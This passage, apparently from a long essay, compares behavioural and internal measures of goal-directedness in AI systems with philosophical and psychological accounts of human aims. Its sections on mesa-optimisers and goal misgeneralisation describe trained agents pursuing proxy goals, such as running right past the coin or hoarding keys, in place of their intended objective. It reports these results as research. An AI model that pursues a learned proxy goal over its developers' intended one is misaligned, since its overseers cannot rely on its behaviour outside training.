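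Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to separate the two. They define goal-directedness as a system's tendency to use the abilities and resources it has for a goal it has been given, and calculate it as

(actual performance − random performance) ÷ (performance with full use of its abilities − random performance).

Suppose a model has to build a tall tower out of two blocks. Picking blocks at random gives an average height of 15 centimetres, and the model can measure blocks well enough to reach 17. If its towers average 16, it scores 0.5, because 16 is halfway between the two. A model that measures badly can still score 1 if it makes full use of the ability it has.

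The experiments used a simulated world of three to five blocks, each 5 to 10 centimetres high. A model could measure a block as often as it liked, but each measurement had a typical error of 10 per cent, so a good estimate required several. One task was to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. Another was to divide the blocks, whose heights the model already knew, into two towers as equal in height as possible. In a harder version, the model also had to build the towers, while the simulation sometimes replaced its action with a random one or interrupted it with an extract from Wikipedia. The last task added measuring to all of this.

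To find out what each model could do, Everitt and colleagues tested the component skills separately, for example by asking only for the height of one block. They then simulated how well the model would do on the whole task if it used those skills fully. They tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. Newer models have since overtaken these, so the method is now more interesting than the scores.

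No model was fully goal-directed on the two tasks that required measuring, although Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came close. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take several measurements, and continued without taking them. The length of the larger task's text did not explain the drop. The models ranked in roughly the same order on each task, which suggests that the score reflects something fairly stable about a model. The score was also distinct from ability, since GPT-4 and GPT-4o were almost perfect at building towers on request but did no better than the others when building was part of a larger plan.

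Gemini 2.0 Flash did better when told to "really go for it" and worse when told that its answer didn't matter, but even with encouragement it fell well short of what it was capable of.

Everitt and colleagues describe these results in terms of motivation and willingness. The data support the more modest description that the models had an ability and did not use it. Developers may have trained them to keep their answers short and finish promptly, which would make them less likely to measure a block ten times. The researchers acknowledge this and compare it to animals trading off a goal against saving energy. They also assume that the models understood how the component skills fitted together. The logs mostly support this assumption, but on three of the four tasks all of the models needed a hint that their first idea might not be the best.

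Psychologists use somewhat similar tests on people. In one, the subject is asked to make words from sets of jumbled letters, some of which cannot form a word, and the psychologist records how long the subject keeps trying. Researchers could also give people the block tasks and score them with the same formula.

### Some goal fits any behaviour

The most common objection to all such measures is that any behaviour is optimal for some goal. If a man wanders around town, his route is optimal under a utility function that gives one point for exactly that route and nothing for any other. An observer who can choose the utility function afterwards will always find one that fits.

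MacDermott and colleagues accept that this would make the measure useless. If the candidate goals may refer to the system's own actions, every system that always responds the same way to a given situation gets the top score. They say there would therefore be little point in measuring how goal-directed a language model is towards the text it produces. They solve this by letting the goals refer only to certain effects of the actions. If the only effect that counts is whether the mouse gets the cheese, there are just three kinds of utility function: the mouse can prefer cheese, prefer no cheese or be indifferent. A mouse that chooses at random then scores zero on all of them. One could also deduct points for complicated utility functions, which would rule out the man's made-to-measure goal.

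This answers the objection, but it requires the observer to decide which effects to look at. If the mouse always runs to the warmest corner, and the observer records only whether it gets the cheese, the mouse may look aimless. MacDermott and colleagues therefore treat the score as a measure of the evidence for a goal, and warn that a low score doesn't show that the system has no goal.

### What the mouse is after

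Rajcic and Søgaard describe three cases in which, they argue, behaviour reveals nothing about goals. In the first, there is no cheese in the grid, so every route is equally good, and a mouse looking for cheese looks the same as one walking at random. In the second, a stone replaces the mouse. It cannot move, so whatever it does is both random and the best it could do. In the third, a black hole replaces the cheese, and the mouse ends up in it whichever way it goes.

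MacDermott and colleagues had proved that a system scores zero for any goal it cannot affect. Rajcic and Søgaard grant that this may deal with some of the cases, but object that zero is then also the highest possible score, so every behaviour is equally goal-directed towards the absent cheese. This seems harmless if the score measures evidence, since a situation in which nothing the system does makes a difference can't provide any. Rajcic and Søgaard suggest that the method of Everitt and colleagues might help, because it accounts for what a system can do. But in these cases the best possible performance equals random performance, so the formula divides zero by zero and gives no answer.

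A hungry mouse that searches an empty grid is looking for cheese, just as the man is looking for his keys. An observer would have to put the mouse in other grids that do contain cheese to find this out. So even on the behavioural view, a system's goal has to include what it would do if things were different, not just what it does on one occasion.

The granularity problem is harder. The earlier example was whether a tennis player wants to win or to win by a certain margin. Similarly, a mouse that runs to the cheese may want that particular piece, any cheese, or just something to stop its hunger, and it may want it now or for later. Swapping the cheese for a different kind or for an olive can test some of these possibilities. But each test distinguishes between only a few descriptions of the goal, and one can always add another condition.

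In the cliff test, for example, MacDermott and colleagues enlarged the goal from one square to as many as four and calculated the best behaviour for each size. The agent went to the nearest goal square. As a result, it looked less directed towards its actual goal, which was now easier to reach by accident, and strongly directed towards a narrower goal consisting of only the nearest squares.

Means and ends are also hard to tell apart. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a system can influence an outcome only through an intermediate step, it will score at least as high for the step as for the outcome. For example, if a woman's decisions about money affect whether she can buy a house only through her savings, those decisions will look at least as strongly directed at having savings as at having a house. Her friends could ask her which she wants, but her answer is also behaviour, and it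 helps only if we have reason to think that it reports what she wants.

Rajcic and Søgaard raise a further problem for cases with more than one agent. If two mice compete for the cheese and one walks away, the other has to decide whether this is a bluff or a poor sense of smell. Good behaviour for each mouse then depends on what the other expects, and the calculations grow exponentially. Game theory can handle small cases. Chess is also a contest, but an observer can score an engine against a particular opponent by treating that opponent's habits as fixed. The score then applies only to that opponent.

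Rajcic and Søgaard conclude from this that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively, because the result depends on the model the observer uses. They are partly right, since the observer chooses the decisions, the effects and the candidate goals. But the mouse's behaviour then determines the score, so two observers who make the same choices will get the same number. The measures are about as objective as the distance between two towns, which depends on whether it is measured by road or in a straight line.

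### Known goals and unknown beliefs

Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) show in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* that a system's past behaviour may not reveal what it will do once something in its surroundings changes, even if an observer knows exactly what it is trying to achieve. Their other assumptions also make prediction easier. The system has correct expectations about what its decisions lead to in familiar surroundings, it always picks the option it expects to work best, and the observer has complete records of the results.

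In their example, a medical AI system chooses between two treatments. Treatment A works for 40 per cent of ordinary patients and treatment B for 60 per cent. Some new patients are also taking a drug that controls their blood pressure. One theory of the disease fits all the past records and implies that A would work for 20 per cent of these patients and B for 80 per cent. Another theory fits the same records equally well but implies 80 per cent for A and 40 per cent for B. A system that relies on the first theory will choose B and one that relies on the second will choose A, even though the two systems would have behaved identically until now.

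Bellot and colleagues prove exactly when an observer can use the records to rule out at least one option after a change of this kind. Roughly, this is easier if the new condition was already common in the records. If the system learns that something has changed but not how, the observer can never rule out any option. The observer also cannot infer some of the system's beliefs. For example, no records can rule out that the system believes a patient from one group would have done just as well had they belonged to another, which is one definition of treating the groups fairly.

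If the goal is also unknown, the records alone do not limit what the system might prefer in the new surroundings. An observer can set some limits by assuming that the system's real goal correlates closely with the recorded results, but these limits are looser than they would be if the goal were known.

These limits on what behaviour can reveal describe the worst case, and an observer can do better. Watching a system in several environments narrows the range of beliefs it could have, as does knowing something about how causes and effects are connected. An observer can also estimate roughly how much harm the system expects its decisions to do. The results matter most for predicting what a system will do in situations where no one has observed it, but they also affect which goals an observer attributes to it. An observer who expects treatment B and sees the system choose A may conclude that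 it is no longer trying to cure people, when it is only relying on a different theory of the disease. An observer could make the same mistake about a human doctor. Taylor was therefore right that beliefs matter as much as desires, even if one infers both from behaviour.

### A thermostat and a tenant

All of these difficulties apply to people too, and the behavioural sense of "goal" allows people and machines to be measured on the same scale. Suppose the goal is to keep a room near 20 degrees, and once an hour the heating can be set to on or off, only one of which helps. A thermostat that always chooses correctly scores 0.69 nats per choice. A tenant who controls the heating by hand and chooses wrongly one time in ten scores 0.37.

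The comparison is fair, but it means only that the goal of keeping the room at 20 degrees predicts the thermostat's choices better than the tenant's, not that the thermostat wants a warm room more than she does. She may have been on the phone, or trying to save money, and over a whole day that goal would predict very little of what she did. Dennett sees this as a difference of degree. He argues that if engineers gave the thermostat more senses and more ways to act, we would have to ascribe more beliefs and goals to it to predict what it does. He may be right, but we would still be ascribing the extra goals only to improve our predictions. The tenant's score would be the same if she didn't mind the cold and was heating the room for a pet.

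## Goals represented inside a system

If the tenant is heating the room for a pet, she has the pet in mind when she turns the dial. Some researchers try to find a similar representation of a goal inside a machine, rather than inferring the goal from what the machine does.

### Search guided by an objective

An influential definition comes from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019), which calls a system an optimiser if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective explicitly represented within the system. The definition depends on how a system works rather than on its effects. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it is not an optimiser, because the search for a way to do this was carried out by its designer and not by the cap. Similarly, training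 optimises an image classifier to make few errors, but the classifier does not, in general, optimise anything itself.

Training is an optimiser by this definition, because it searches through possible weights for ones that reduce the loss. The network it produces may be an optimiser too. Hubinger and colleagues call such a network a mesa-optimiser and its objective a mesa-objective. Programmers don't specify the mesa-objective, which can be any objective that led to good scores in training. Suppose an agent earns a reward for reaching doors, and every door in its training mazes is red. Its mesa-objective may be to reach doors or to reach red things, and nobody could tell which until they put it in a maze with blue doors and red objects that aren't doors.

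Ngo thought this definition was a promising start but found explicit representation tricky. He asked what, if anything, is explicitly represented in a human brain. Nobody can point to the part of the woman's brain that represents the goal of starting a family, so a definition that required something like a line of code might imply that she has no such goal. He also objected that the definition does not distinguish human planners from gradient descent, the usual training procedure, which only searches for the next small change to the weights. Hubinger and colleagues themselves say it is unclear whether a system needs internal search to pursue a coherent objective, or whether search is enough.

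A system can represent a goal without being an optimiser, because it need not search. The state that stands for the outcome and steers the system towards it may be spread over millions of neurons or connections. To show that such a state exists, researchers need evidence that it varies with the outcome it supposedly stands for, and that altering it changes the system's choices accordingly. They have found the first kind of evidence much more often than the second.

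### How training can produce another goal

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) reports the classic experiments on learned goals. One used CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps past enemies to reach a coin. Reaching the coin earned 10 points, and nothing else earned any. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level, next to a wall.

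An untrained network picks its moves more or less at random. Sometimes the character reaches the coin, and training strengthens whatever in the network led to that, which could be a response to the coin, a response to the wall or a plain tendency to go right. All of these earn the same 10 points on every level, so the reward doesn't distinguish the one the designers intended from the others. Going right is probably the easiest to learn, since it works whether or not the coin is in view. Once going right brings the character to the coin every time, training has no errors left to correct.

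Langosco and colleagues then put the coin in random places. The agent still avoided the obstacles skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. They argue that this kind of failure requires training varied enough for the agent to learn a general skill instead of memorising sequences of moves, and a proxy that correlates with the reward during training but not afterwards. Placing the coin at random in 2 per cent of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a replication in which an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to find them everywhere.

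To check whether the agent was heading for the wall or simply going right, Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable. The agent reached it 114 times and went straight through every time. But their training method also produced a second component, called the critic, which estimates how much reward is still to come. Its estimates were highest when the character was just in front of the wall, and the coin made no discernible difference to them. In this method, the critic only helps to train the component that picks the moves. Its estimates stand for something like an outcome, but they are not a represented goal because they do not affect the agent's moves at run time.

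In another experiment, the agent collected keys and used them to open chests in a maze. Only opening chests earned a reward, and each chest used up a key. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, and the test mazes had twice as many keys as chests. In the test mazes, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although it needed only half of them. Sometimes it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which only showed how many it was carrying.

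*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) explains why training had not prevented this. It compares an agent that values only chests with one that also values keys for their own sake. In most mazes with 3 keys and 10 chests, both agents end up opening chests, though the second may fetch keys sooner than it should. Training on these mazes therefore gives both agents nearly the same reward. In most mazes with 10 keys and 3 chests, the second agent makes long detours for keys and reaches the chests late. People can develop similar habits, such as continuing to save long after they have enough for anything they want to buy.

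These experiments show that a system's behavioural goal can differ from its task objective, but not that the agents represented a goal internally. Their tendency to move right could be a reflex, with no state inside the network that stands for the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues say that their work does not demonstrate mesa-optimisation.

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) studies a network that guides a mouse through a maze to a piece of cheese. It identifies 11 channels that seemed to track where the cheese was. Each channel is a set of activations, the numbers a network computes while it processes an input, laid out roughly like a map of the maze. When the researchers wrote a high value into one of these channels near a chosen square, the mouse tended to go there instead. Editing one channel scored an average of 0.647 on a 0-to-1 scale of how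 likely the mouse was to follow the path to that square, and editing all 11 scored 0.695. Moving the cheese itself worked better, so the network must have had other ways of tracking it.

The channels vary with the position of the cheese, and altering them redirects the mouse, so this is evidence of both kinds. The channels may represent a belief about where the cheese is rather than a goal of getting it. A person can know where the cheese is without wanting any. But the distinction matters less for a network that only ever moves a mouse through mazes, because it has little other use for the information.

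### A language model in a grid

A language model can use the same information in many ways, which makes its goals harder to find. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* describes an attempt to find them in GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model whose weights are public. The model received a text grid with separate symbols for walls, open squares, the goal and its own position. Its instructions were to reach the goal in as few steps as possible. It reasoned briefly, chose one move and then received the updated grid.

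The researchers used 300 grids, from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares, and ran the model ten times on each. The model chose the best available move 97 per cent of the time in the smallest grids and 79 per cent of the time in the largest. It always did so in grids without inner walls, but only 67 per cent of the time in the most maze-like ones. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference. This suggests that the model was responding to the task and not to accidental features of the layout.

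They then added keys. When a locked door blocked the way, the model always fetched the key, opened the door and reached the goal. When they removed the door but left the key, the model still fetched the key in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its mistaken moves were towards the key. In a third setting, two equally short paths led to the goal, and one had a useless key on it. The model picked up the key in 67.3 per cent of runs. It reached the goal 71.4 per cent of the time, compared with 75.5 per cent in matching grids without a key.

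The figure of 67.3 per cent is less striking than it looks, because the two paths were equally short and a model unaffected by keys would take the one with the key about half of the time. It might do so more often if it was biased towards that side of the grid. The 17 per cent is better evidence that the key attracted the model, especially together with the direction of its mistakes. The researchers suggest that the model had learned from its training data to associate keys with progress in games. The prompt may also have contributed, since it explained at length how to use keys and doors and included an example grid with both.

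In the grid with no door, the model left the key alone 83 per cent of the time. When it did pick up the key, it may have had only the goal in the prompt and misjudged what reaching it required. Counting keys cannot show whether it made this mistake or had a second goal of collecting keys, so the researchers also looked inside the model, though only in the grids without keys.

#### The map

The researchers trained a probe, a small separate network, to predict what was on each square from the model's activations. It classified about 70 per cent of squares correctly and was particularly good at finding the goal, although it often marked neighbouring squares as the goal too. Even in the largest grids, its top prediction for the goal was on average less than two steps off. A simpler probe that could only add up weighted activations got 39 per cent of the squares right in grids where the first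 probe got 76 per cent. After the model had reasoned about its move, accuracy fell from 75 to 60 per cent, perhaps because the whole map was no longer necessary once the model had selected a move.

The researchers used this map to check whether the model's mistakes made sense given what it "believed" about the grid. On average, 58 per cent of the moves that were wrong in the real grid would have been right if the decoded map had been accurate. They infer that many failures came from an imprecise picture of the grid and not from a lack of goal-directedness. That is plausible, but between 61 and 87 per cent of the moves that were wrong according to the decoded map, depending on the grid's size, were right in the real grid. The probe had presumably missed something the model had access to in those cases, so a mismatch between the decoded map and the real grid may be the probe's error and not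 the model's.

#### The plan

Another probe predicted the model's next ten moves from its activations, all at once so that later predictions could not depend on earlier ones. The best probe predicted the next move correctly 41.5 per cent of the time before the model reasoned and 66.5 per cent afterwards. Before reasoning, it predicted all five of the next moves correctly 7.3 per cent of the time, compared with about 0.1 per cent for random guessing. But moves in a grid often repeat, so guessing the same direction five times would probably also beat 0.1 per cent, which makes the evidence for a longer plan weaker than the comparison suggests.

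#### Does any of it steer the model?

The researchers used activation patching. They ran the model on two grids that differed only in the position of the goal or the agent and required different moves. Then they copied activations from one run into the other to see whether the model's move changed. Copying a single layer never changed the move in 456 attempts. Copying all layers at once did change it, but only at the words describing the grid or just before the answer. This second result is not very informative, because copying all layers at those positions is much like giving the model the other grid or the other answer, respectively.

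The model's activations contain the position of the goal, but the experiment did not identify a particular state that steers the model towards it. Finding a position in the activations also does not show that the model is trying to reach it, since the probe found walls too. If the prompt had told the model to avoid the square marked G, the probe might have found that square just as easily. A represented goal would have to include whatever makes the model go to G instead of somewhere else. Researchers could look for this by changing the instruction while keeping the grid the same, then checking which activations changed and whether copying them into another run redirected the model.

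### Can a probe detect goals in general?

In *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, Xu and Rivera (2024) tried to detect whether a system is goal-directed without identifying its goal. They generated each policy in one of two equally likely ways. Either they chose a reward function at random and worked out the best policy for it, or they chose a policy at random. They then trained a classifier to estimate the probability, p, that a given policy was generated the first way. They defined the policy's goal-directedness as p ÷ (1 − p), so a policy with p = 0.8 scores 4 and one with p = 0.5 scores 1.

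They also distinguish dense rewards, which come at nearly every step, from sparse ones, which come rarely. They regard policies that suit sparse rewards as more goal-directed, because an agent rewarded only at the end of a long route has to act for the sake of distant results.

To apply this idea to language models, researchers trained copies of Llama-2-7B, a model from Meta, on maths problems. The loss was computed on every token for some copies and on only one randomly chosen token for others. A classifier learned to tell the two groups apart by their activations. It also worked on models trained on different maths problems, and it placed models whose loss was computed on ten tokens between the two groups.

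The classifier clearly detected something, but probably not goal-directedness. A sparse reward requires foresight when earlier actions affect later ones. Here the text was fixed, so the model's prediction of one token did not affect what came next. Counting fewer tokens gave the model less feedback per text without making its goal more distant. Xu and Rivera also tested the classifier on a taxi-driving game. They took trained policies and randomly replaced some of the actions that kept the taxi still with actions that moved it. This should have made the policies less goal-directed, but the classifier rated them higher than the originals. Xu and Rivera call these results inconclusive and acknowledge that there is no firm standard to check such a classifier against.

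Rajcic and Søgaard object to the whole approach, arguing that different systems, or even different parts of one system, may pursue the same goal by different internal means, so a probe that works on one may fail on another. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two sorting tasks, and then trained a probe to identify a network's task from its weights. The probe did no better than chance. This result is a reason for caution about reading goals from weights, but Xu and Rivera used activations. The small networks were also classifiers, which are poor examples of systems with goals.

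Their other argument is that a goal may depend on things outside the system. A mouse may be looking for cheese while being aware only that it is looking for something yellow. Langosco and colleagues produced almost exactly this case when they trained an agent to reach a yellow line and then offered it a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89 per cent of the time. But this seems to be a reason to distinguish two senses of "goal". In ordinary mazes, "it is after the cheese" describes the mouse's behavioural goal well enough, while its represented goal is something yellow. Looking inside the mouse could reveal that difference before anyone tested it with a yellow object other than cheese.

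Rajcic and Søgaard argue more convincingly that a probe cannot establish which goal is present. A probe can only sort activations into the categories its makers gave it. One trained to distinguish "cheese" from "no cheese" has no output for "cheese, but only if the cat is away". Xu and Rivera's classifier does not identify a goal at all. Editing activations helps, as it did with the maze network, but each edit, like each behavioural test, rules out only some descriptions of the goal.

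A system may also have no internal state that represents its goal. Rajcic and Søgaard cite research by El-Gaby and colleagues on mice whose brain cells tracked their progress through a task. Rajcic and Søgaard take this to mean that an animal can reach a goal without representing it explicitly. If so, failing to find a represented goal would not show that a system's behaviour was not goal-directed.

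### Four cases

An image classifier does not represent a goal. Some of its internal states represent features of the picture, such as the black patches around a panda's eyes, and altering these states can change its answer. But none of them represents an outcome that the answer is meant to bring about.

A thermostat represents a goal in a minimal sense. Its setting of 20 degrees stands for a room temperature, and if someone turns the dial to 22, the thermostat will heat the room to 22. It is not an optimiser, because it only compares two temperatures and does not search among different ways of warming the room. Anyone who thinks it absurd to credit a thermostat with a goal could require that a system also search among alternatives, but would then have to say that a person acting from habit, without weighing alternatives, has no goal.

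A search-based chess engine meets even the strict definition, because it searches for moves that score well on the evaluation function written into it. A programmer can see this in the code without using a probe. If the programmer reversed the scores, the engine would use the same search to find losing moves.

A person almost certainly has represented goals too, although nobody knows what form they take in the brain. A man searching his coat for his keys can say what he is looking for, and if he remembers leaving them at the office, he will go there instead. The engine does something similar when its opponent blocks a line of attack and it finds another. In this respect it resembles the man more than the thermostat, which can respond in only one way. But the engine's goal consists of board positions and numbers, and it cannot adopt a different one, whereas the man may give up the search halfway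 through because he would rather walk than drive.

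## What human aims consist of

A man who stops looking for his keys because he would rather walk hasn't failed at anything. He only wanted the keys in order to drive, so the search no longer has a point. If even a two-minute search depends on what else a person wants, larger aims, such as starting a family or working for a charity that tries to end poverty, presumably depend on much more.

### A definition from psychology

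Psychologists use the word "goal" very broadly. *Why we should talk about option generation in decision-making research* quotes an influential 1996 definition by Austin and Vancouver, which describes goals as internal representations of desired states. The definition covers both the body's temperature set point and outcomes that take a lifetime to reach. The set point works much like a thermostat's dial, so the definition applies to a thermostat nearly as well as it does to the body.

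Elliot and Fryer offered a narrower definition in 2008, after noticing that many psychologists used the word "goal" without defining it. According to *On Having a Goal* (Ramnerö and Törneke, 2014), they define a goal as a mental representation of a future object that an organism is committed to approaching or avoiding. The representation has to guide what the organism does now, as when someone saves up for a winter coat. Immediate reactions to a stimulus, such as shivering, don't count. Goals in this sense can also be separate from bodily needs. *Active Inference, homeostatic regulation and adaptive behavioural control* gives the example of wanting to go to a fancy restaurant, which is related to hunger but can lead a person to look for a restaurant when they aren't hungry.

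Behaviourists distrust this way of talking, because something in the future cannot cause anything now. B. F. Skinner held that a man who says he is looking for his glasses is in effect reporting that he has found them before by behaving this way. Ramnerö and Törneke write as behaviour analysts themselves, but they see that this account is hard to apply to a goal such as world peace, which has no counterpart in anyone's past. They also argue, against Elliot and Fryer, that a goal has nothing to represent because the future doesn't exist yet. This objection seems less serious, since an architect's drawing can represent a house that nobody has built, and once the house is built, anyone can check whether it matches the drawing.

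Noba's *Motives and Goals*, part of an online psychology textbook, contrasts clearly defined goals, such as stepping onto the surface of Mars, with abstract ones that nobody ever fully completes. A man who works at a charity to end poverty may never see it end, but the goal can still shape forty years of his work.

### Deciding and planning

Elliot and Fryer's definition doesn't explain what it is to be committed. Suppose the woman has liked the idea of having children for years and one day decides that she will. Bratman (1987), in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason*, treats her new intention as a different kind of state from her earlier desire. Alonso (2024) explains the difference in *A Hybrid View of Commitment*. Her desire left the question open, so she could also want to spend her thirties sailing round the world, and waver between the two every week, without anything being wrong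 with her desires. Once she intends to have children, she regards the question as settled and normally won't reopen it unless something relevant changes. She also starts looking for means, so she has to think about money, a bigger flat and when to tell her employer.

Plans also rule out options. According to Lund University's *2016 Michael Bratman* (2016), an abstract of lectures by Bratman, a person's existing plans raise the problem of how to carry them out and filter the possible solutions. People often desire two things that cannot both happen, but planning on both is irrational. A woman who intends to have a baby next winter may also want to spend that winter alone at a polar station, but she cannot sensibly intend to do both.

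In *Two Faces of Intention*, Bratman points out that people sometimes choose between options that attract them equally. A couple who like two towns equally still have to live in one, and once they have picked it, they can start looking for a school there. Their plan need not go much further. According to Metapsychology's review of Bratman's later book, *Planning, Time, and Self-Governance*, plans typically contain sub-plans and leave many details for later. For example, a man intends to help end poverty, so he intends to run a cash programme in one district, and so to finish a budget by Friday. He doesn't know what he will be doing about poverty in ten years, and he doesn't need to yet.

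Alonso thinks that a commitment, in the ordinary sense, combines an intention with the endorsement of a reason or norm behind it, so it can survive some good reasons for doing something else. He thinks intention alone is too unsteady to count. He imagines a person doodling in a coffee shop for no reason. The doodler intends to doodle and will go back to it after someone asks the time, but will give it up for almost anything, such as a chat with a pleasant neighbour who comes in. If the neighbour is obnoxious, doodling becomes a way to avoid him, and the doodler may carry on even when their spouse wants to leave.

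The woman and the man will need this steadiness, because each has other aims. The man may want to be at home in the evenings with his own children. Such conflict can cause practical problems. Ramnerö and Törneke cite a study of patients in treatment for anxiety disorders, in which those who named conflicting personal goals tended to cooperate less and were more likely to drop out. This is only a correlation, and the conflict may have been a symptom of the patients' difficulties rather than a cause.

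An aim that no reason could change would be an obsession. If a trial showed that the charity's payments did no good, a sensible man would look for another way to reduce poverty. If the woman learned that she could not bear children and decided to adopt, she might be changing her aim, or she might be discovering that her aim had always been to bring up children. Someone watching a mouse and a piece of cheese has similar trouble describing the mouse's goal, but the woman can consider both descriptions of her own aim and decide which one matters to her. She could also give up the idea while she still had the means to pursue it, because she judged that caring for her sick partner was more important.

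### Taking sides among one's desires

People have desires, and they also approve or disapprove of them. In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), the philosopher Harry Frankfurt distinguished wanting to do something from wanting a particular desire to move you to act. He called the latter a second-order volition. One of his examples is a drug addict who hates his addiction and wants his desire to stay clean to win. Another addict takes the drug whenever his craving for it is his strongest desire, and doesn't care which of his desires moves him. Frankfurt called the second man a "wanton", and thought that animals and very young children were wantons too. The wanton addict may still reason very cleverly about how to get the drug.

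A person can be a wanton about one thing and not about another. According to *Frankfurt's Theory*, a Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi course page, the second addict acts wantonly because he forms no second-order volition about his addiction in particular. The woman probably has no view on whether her desire for tea should prevail over her desire for coffee, but she may well have one about her desire for children. If she came to think she wanted them only because her mother kept asking, she might no longer want that desire to determine what she does.

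The philosopher Gary Watson objected that people deciding what to do usually ask which course of action is worth taking, not which of their desires to act on. He also asked why a second-order desire should represent a person any more than a first-order one, since it is just another desire. Watson seems right about the man at the charity, who probably thinks a lot about poor households and very little about his own motives. But his account still requires the ability to judge that something one wants isn't worth having, and a chess engine can't make that judgement about checkmate.

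### Wanting what one doesn't yet understand

A woman who has never been a parent hears from friends with children that parenthood changed what they cared about. In *Aspiration* (2018), the philosopher Agnes Callard asks how people can rationally work towards values they don't yet have. Katsafanas (2019), in *Review of Agnes Callard, Aspiration*, retells Callard's example of two students in a music class. One wants only a good grade. The other wants one too, but would turn down any easy way of getting it that taught her nothing about music. She can't say what she expects music to give her, and she may have to promise herself chocolate to get through a symphony.

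Callard argues that the second student acts on a special kind of reason, which she calls proleptic. It appeals to the student's current liking for good grades but also reflects the person she is trying to become. Callard thinks we need such reasons because a weak desire for music can explain why someone listens to a little of it, but not why she tries to want it more. Callard also uses the example of infertility. It seems reasonable for the woman to grieve if she learns she cannot have children, even though she has never known what she is missing.

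Katsafanas doubts that any of this requires a special kind of reason. He used to detest running, but made himself do it because he liked being outside, clearing his mind and facing a challenge. Running got easier, he noticed things about it that he enjoyed, and in the end he loved it for its own sake. He had enough ordinary reasons to run at every stage, though the reasons changed. He also thinks that people don't fully understand their goals in most of what they do, including arguing with a friend.

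His explanation is simpler and seems to fit most cases, including that of someone who joins a charity out of guilt and stays because he has come to care about the people it helps. He and Callard both accept that people deliberately set out to acquire new values, but they disagree about how to explain such changes. So the woman can have an aim that she expects to understand better once she has achieved it.

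### Goals that people make up

People also invent goals for fun. Gareth Wild, for example, set out to park in every space in a supermarket's car park. *Goals as reward-producing programs* (Davidson, Todd and colleagues, 2025) cites him as an example of how peculiar human goals can be, and describes an experiment on what goals people come up with.

Participants explored a simulated child's bedroom full of balls, blocks and furniture. Each had to invent a single-player game with a scoring system, using only what was in the room. They described the game in their own words and could then play and revise it. The researchers contacted 192 people, of whom 114 finished, and collected 98 usable games.

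The researchers translated each game by hand into a program that scores a record of a player's actions. In one game, the player throws a ball at a wall and gets a point for catching or touching it afterwards. The program has to check that the player lets go of the ball, the moving ball hits the wall, and the player then touches it again. A description of a final state, such as "the ball is in the bin", could not capture this because the order of events matters.

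The programs contained 126 different structures, such as "the player is holding an object". The five most common accounted for almost half of all occurrences, and half of the 126 occurred only once. So people built their games largely from shared parts but often added something of their own. They also used common sense, in that nobody wanted the player to stack balls, though a few participants wanted the player to throw blocks.

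Davidson and colleagues then built a model that generates games. It learned what makes a program look like a human's game by comparing the 98 human-made games with about 100,000 corrupted versions, in which the researchers had replaced a random part of the program. The model then repeatedly altered and recombined programs, keeping the best example of each type. It produced 2,000 games, most of them of types that no participant had thought of.

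A hundred other people rated a selection of these games and the real ones without knowing which were which. Their ratings showed no significant difference between the real games and the model's games of the same types. They found the model's games of new types harder to understand, less fun to play and less human-like. In one of these, the player had to throw golf balls into a bin but lost four points for each ball in it. The raters didn't agree very closely, and the lack of a significant difference doesn't prove that the model's games of the same types were as good as the real ones.

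The study makes it plausible that some human goals resemble task objectives, since a short program can score a player's success at them. But the researchers selected for such goals by requiring a scoring system and excluding participants whose games needed too much interpretation. They also say it isn't obvious how to write "I want to do well in school" as a program. It is also unclear whether anyone could write one for the goal of ending poverty.

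The model also doesn't explain why anyone would choose one game over another. Davidson and colleagues suggest that curiosity or a sense of learning something might guide the choice. In *Subjective functions*, Gershman (2025) proposes that an agent can select its goals using a higher-order objective that depends on features of the agent itself rather than on an external task. His main example is expected prediction error, which is roughly how wrong the agent expects its predictions to be. Whether or not that is the right quantity, people plainly have some way of coming up with goals, whereas programmers choose the goals of a chess engine.

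### A cup of tea and a sales quota

Families and the end of poverty are unusual goals. Most of what people aim at in a day is a lot smaller.

Suppose the woman, at her desk, reaches for a cup of tea. *GOALIATH*, which presents a theory of goal-directed behaviour, cites evidence that people form internal representations of the outcomes their actions are likely to produce. Presumably some representation of having the cup guides her hand. That evidence doesn't show that desire plays any part. Psychologists bring in desires and motives largely because people, unlike very simple machines, don't always react the same way to the same circumstances. For example, the woman may leave the same cup alone an hour later.

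While a woman reaches for a cup of tea, she isn't weighing up alternatives or learning to value anything new, and she has no opinion on whether she ought to want tea. A robot arm that steers its gripper to a cup by camera does much the same thing. The main difference is that she can stop for reasons unrelated to the movement, such as remembering that the cup belongs to a colleague with a cold.

An errand takes slightly more commitment. *Continuous goal representations* describes someone who wants to water the plant on their desk and goes to the kitchen for the watering can, but once there can't remember why they came. The trip to the kitchen was only a means to water the plant, but the person finished it after forgetting that goal.

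Suppose a manager tells a salesman to sell forty phone contracts by the end of the month. The salesman plans his calls, cancels a day off and stops asking himself whether to bother, so he has an intention in Bratman's sense. He may not care about phone contracts, and may have accepted the quota only to keep his job. Targets can still be effective in such cases. Ramnerö and Törneke say that goal setting has been studied most in workplaces, and that its effect on productivity is most consistent there.

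The salesman will grumble and adjust his aim if the manager raises the quota to fifty, but the woman would not adjust hers if someone told her to have four children instead of two.

### Trying to win for one evening

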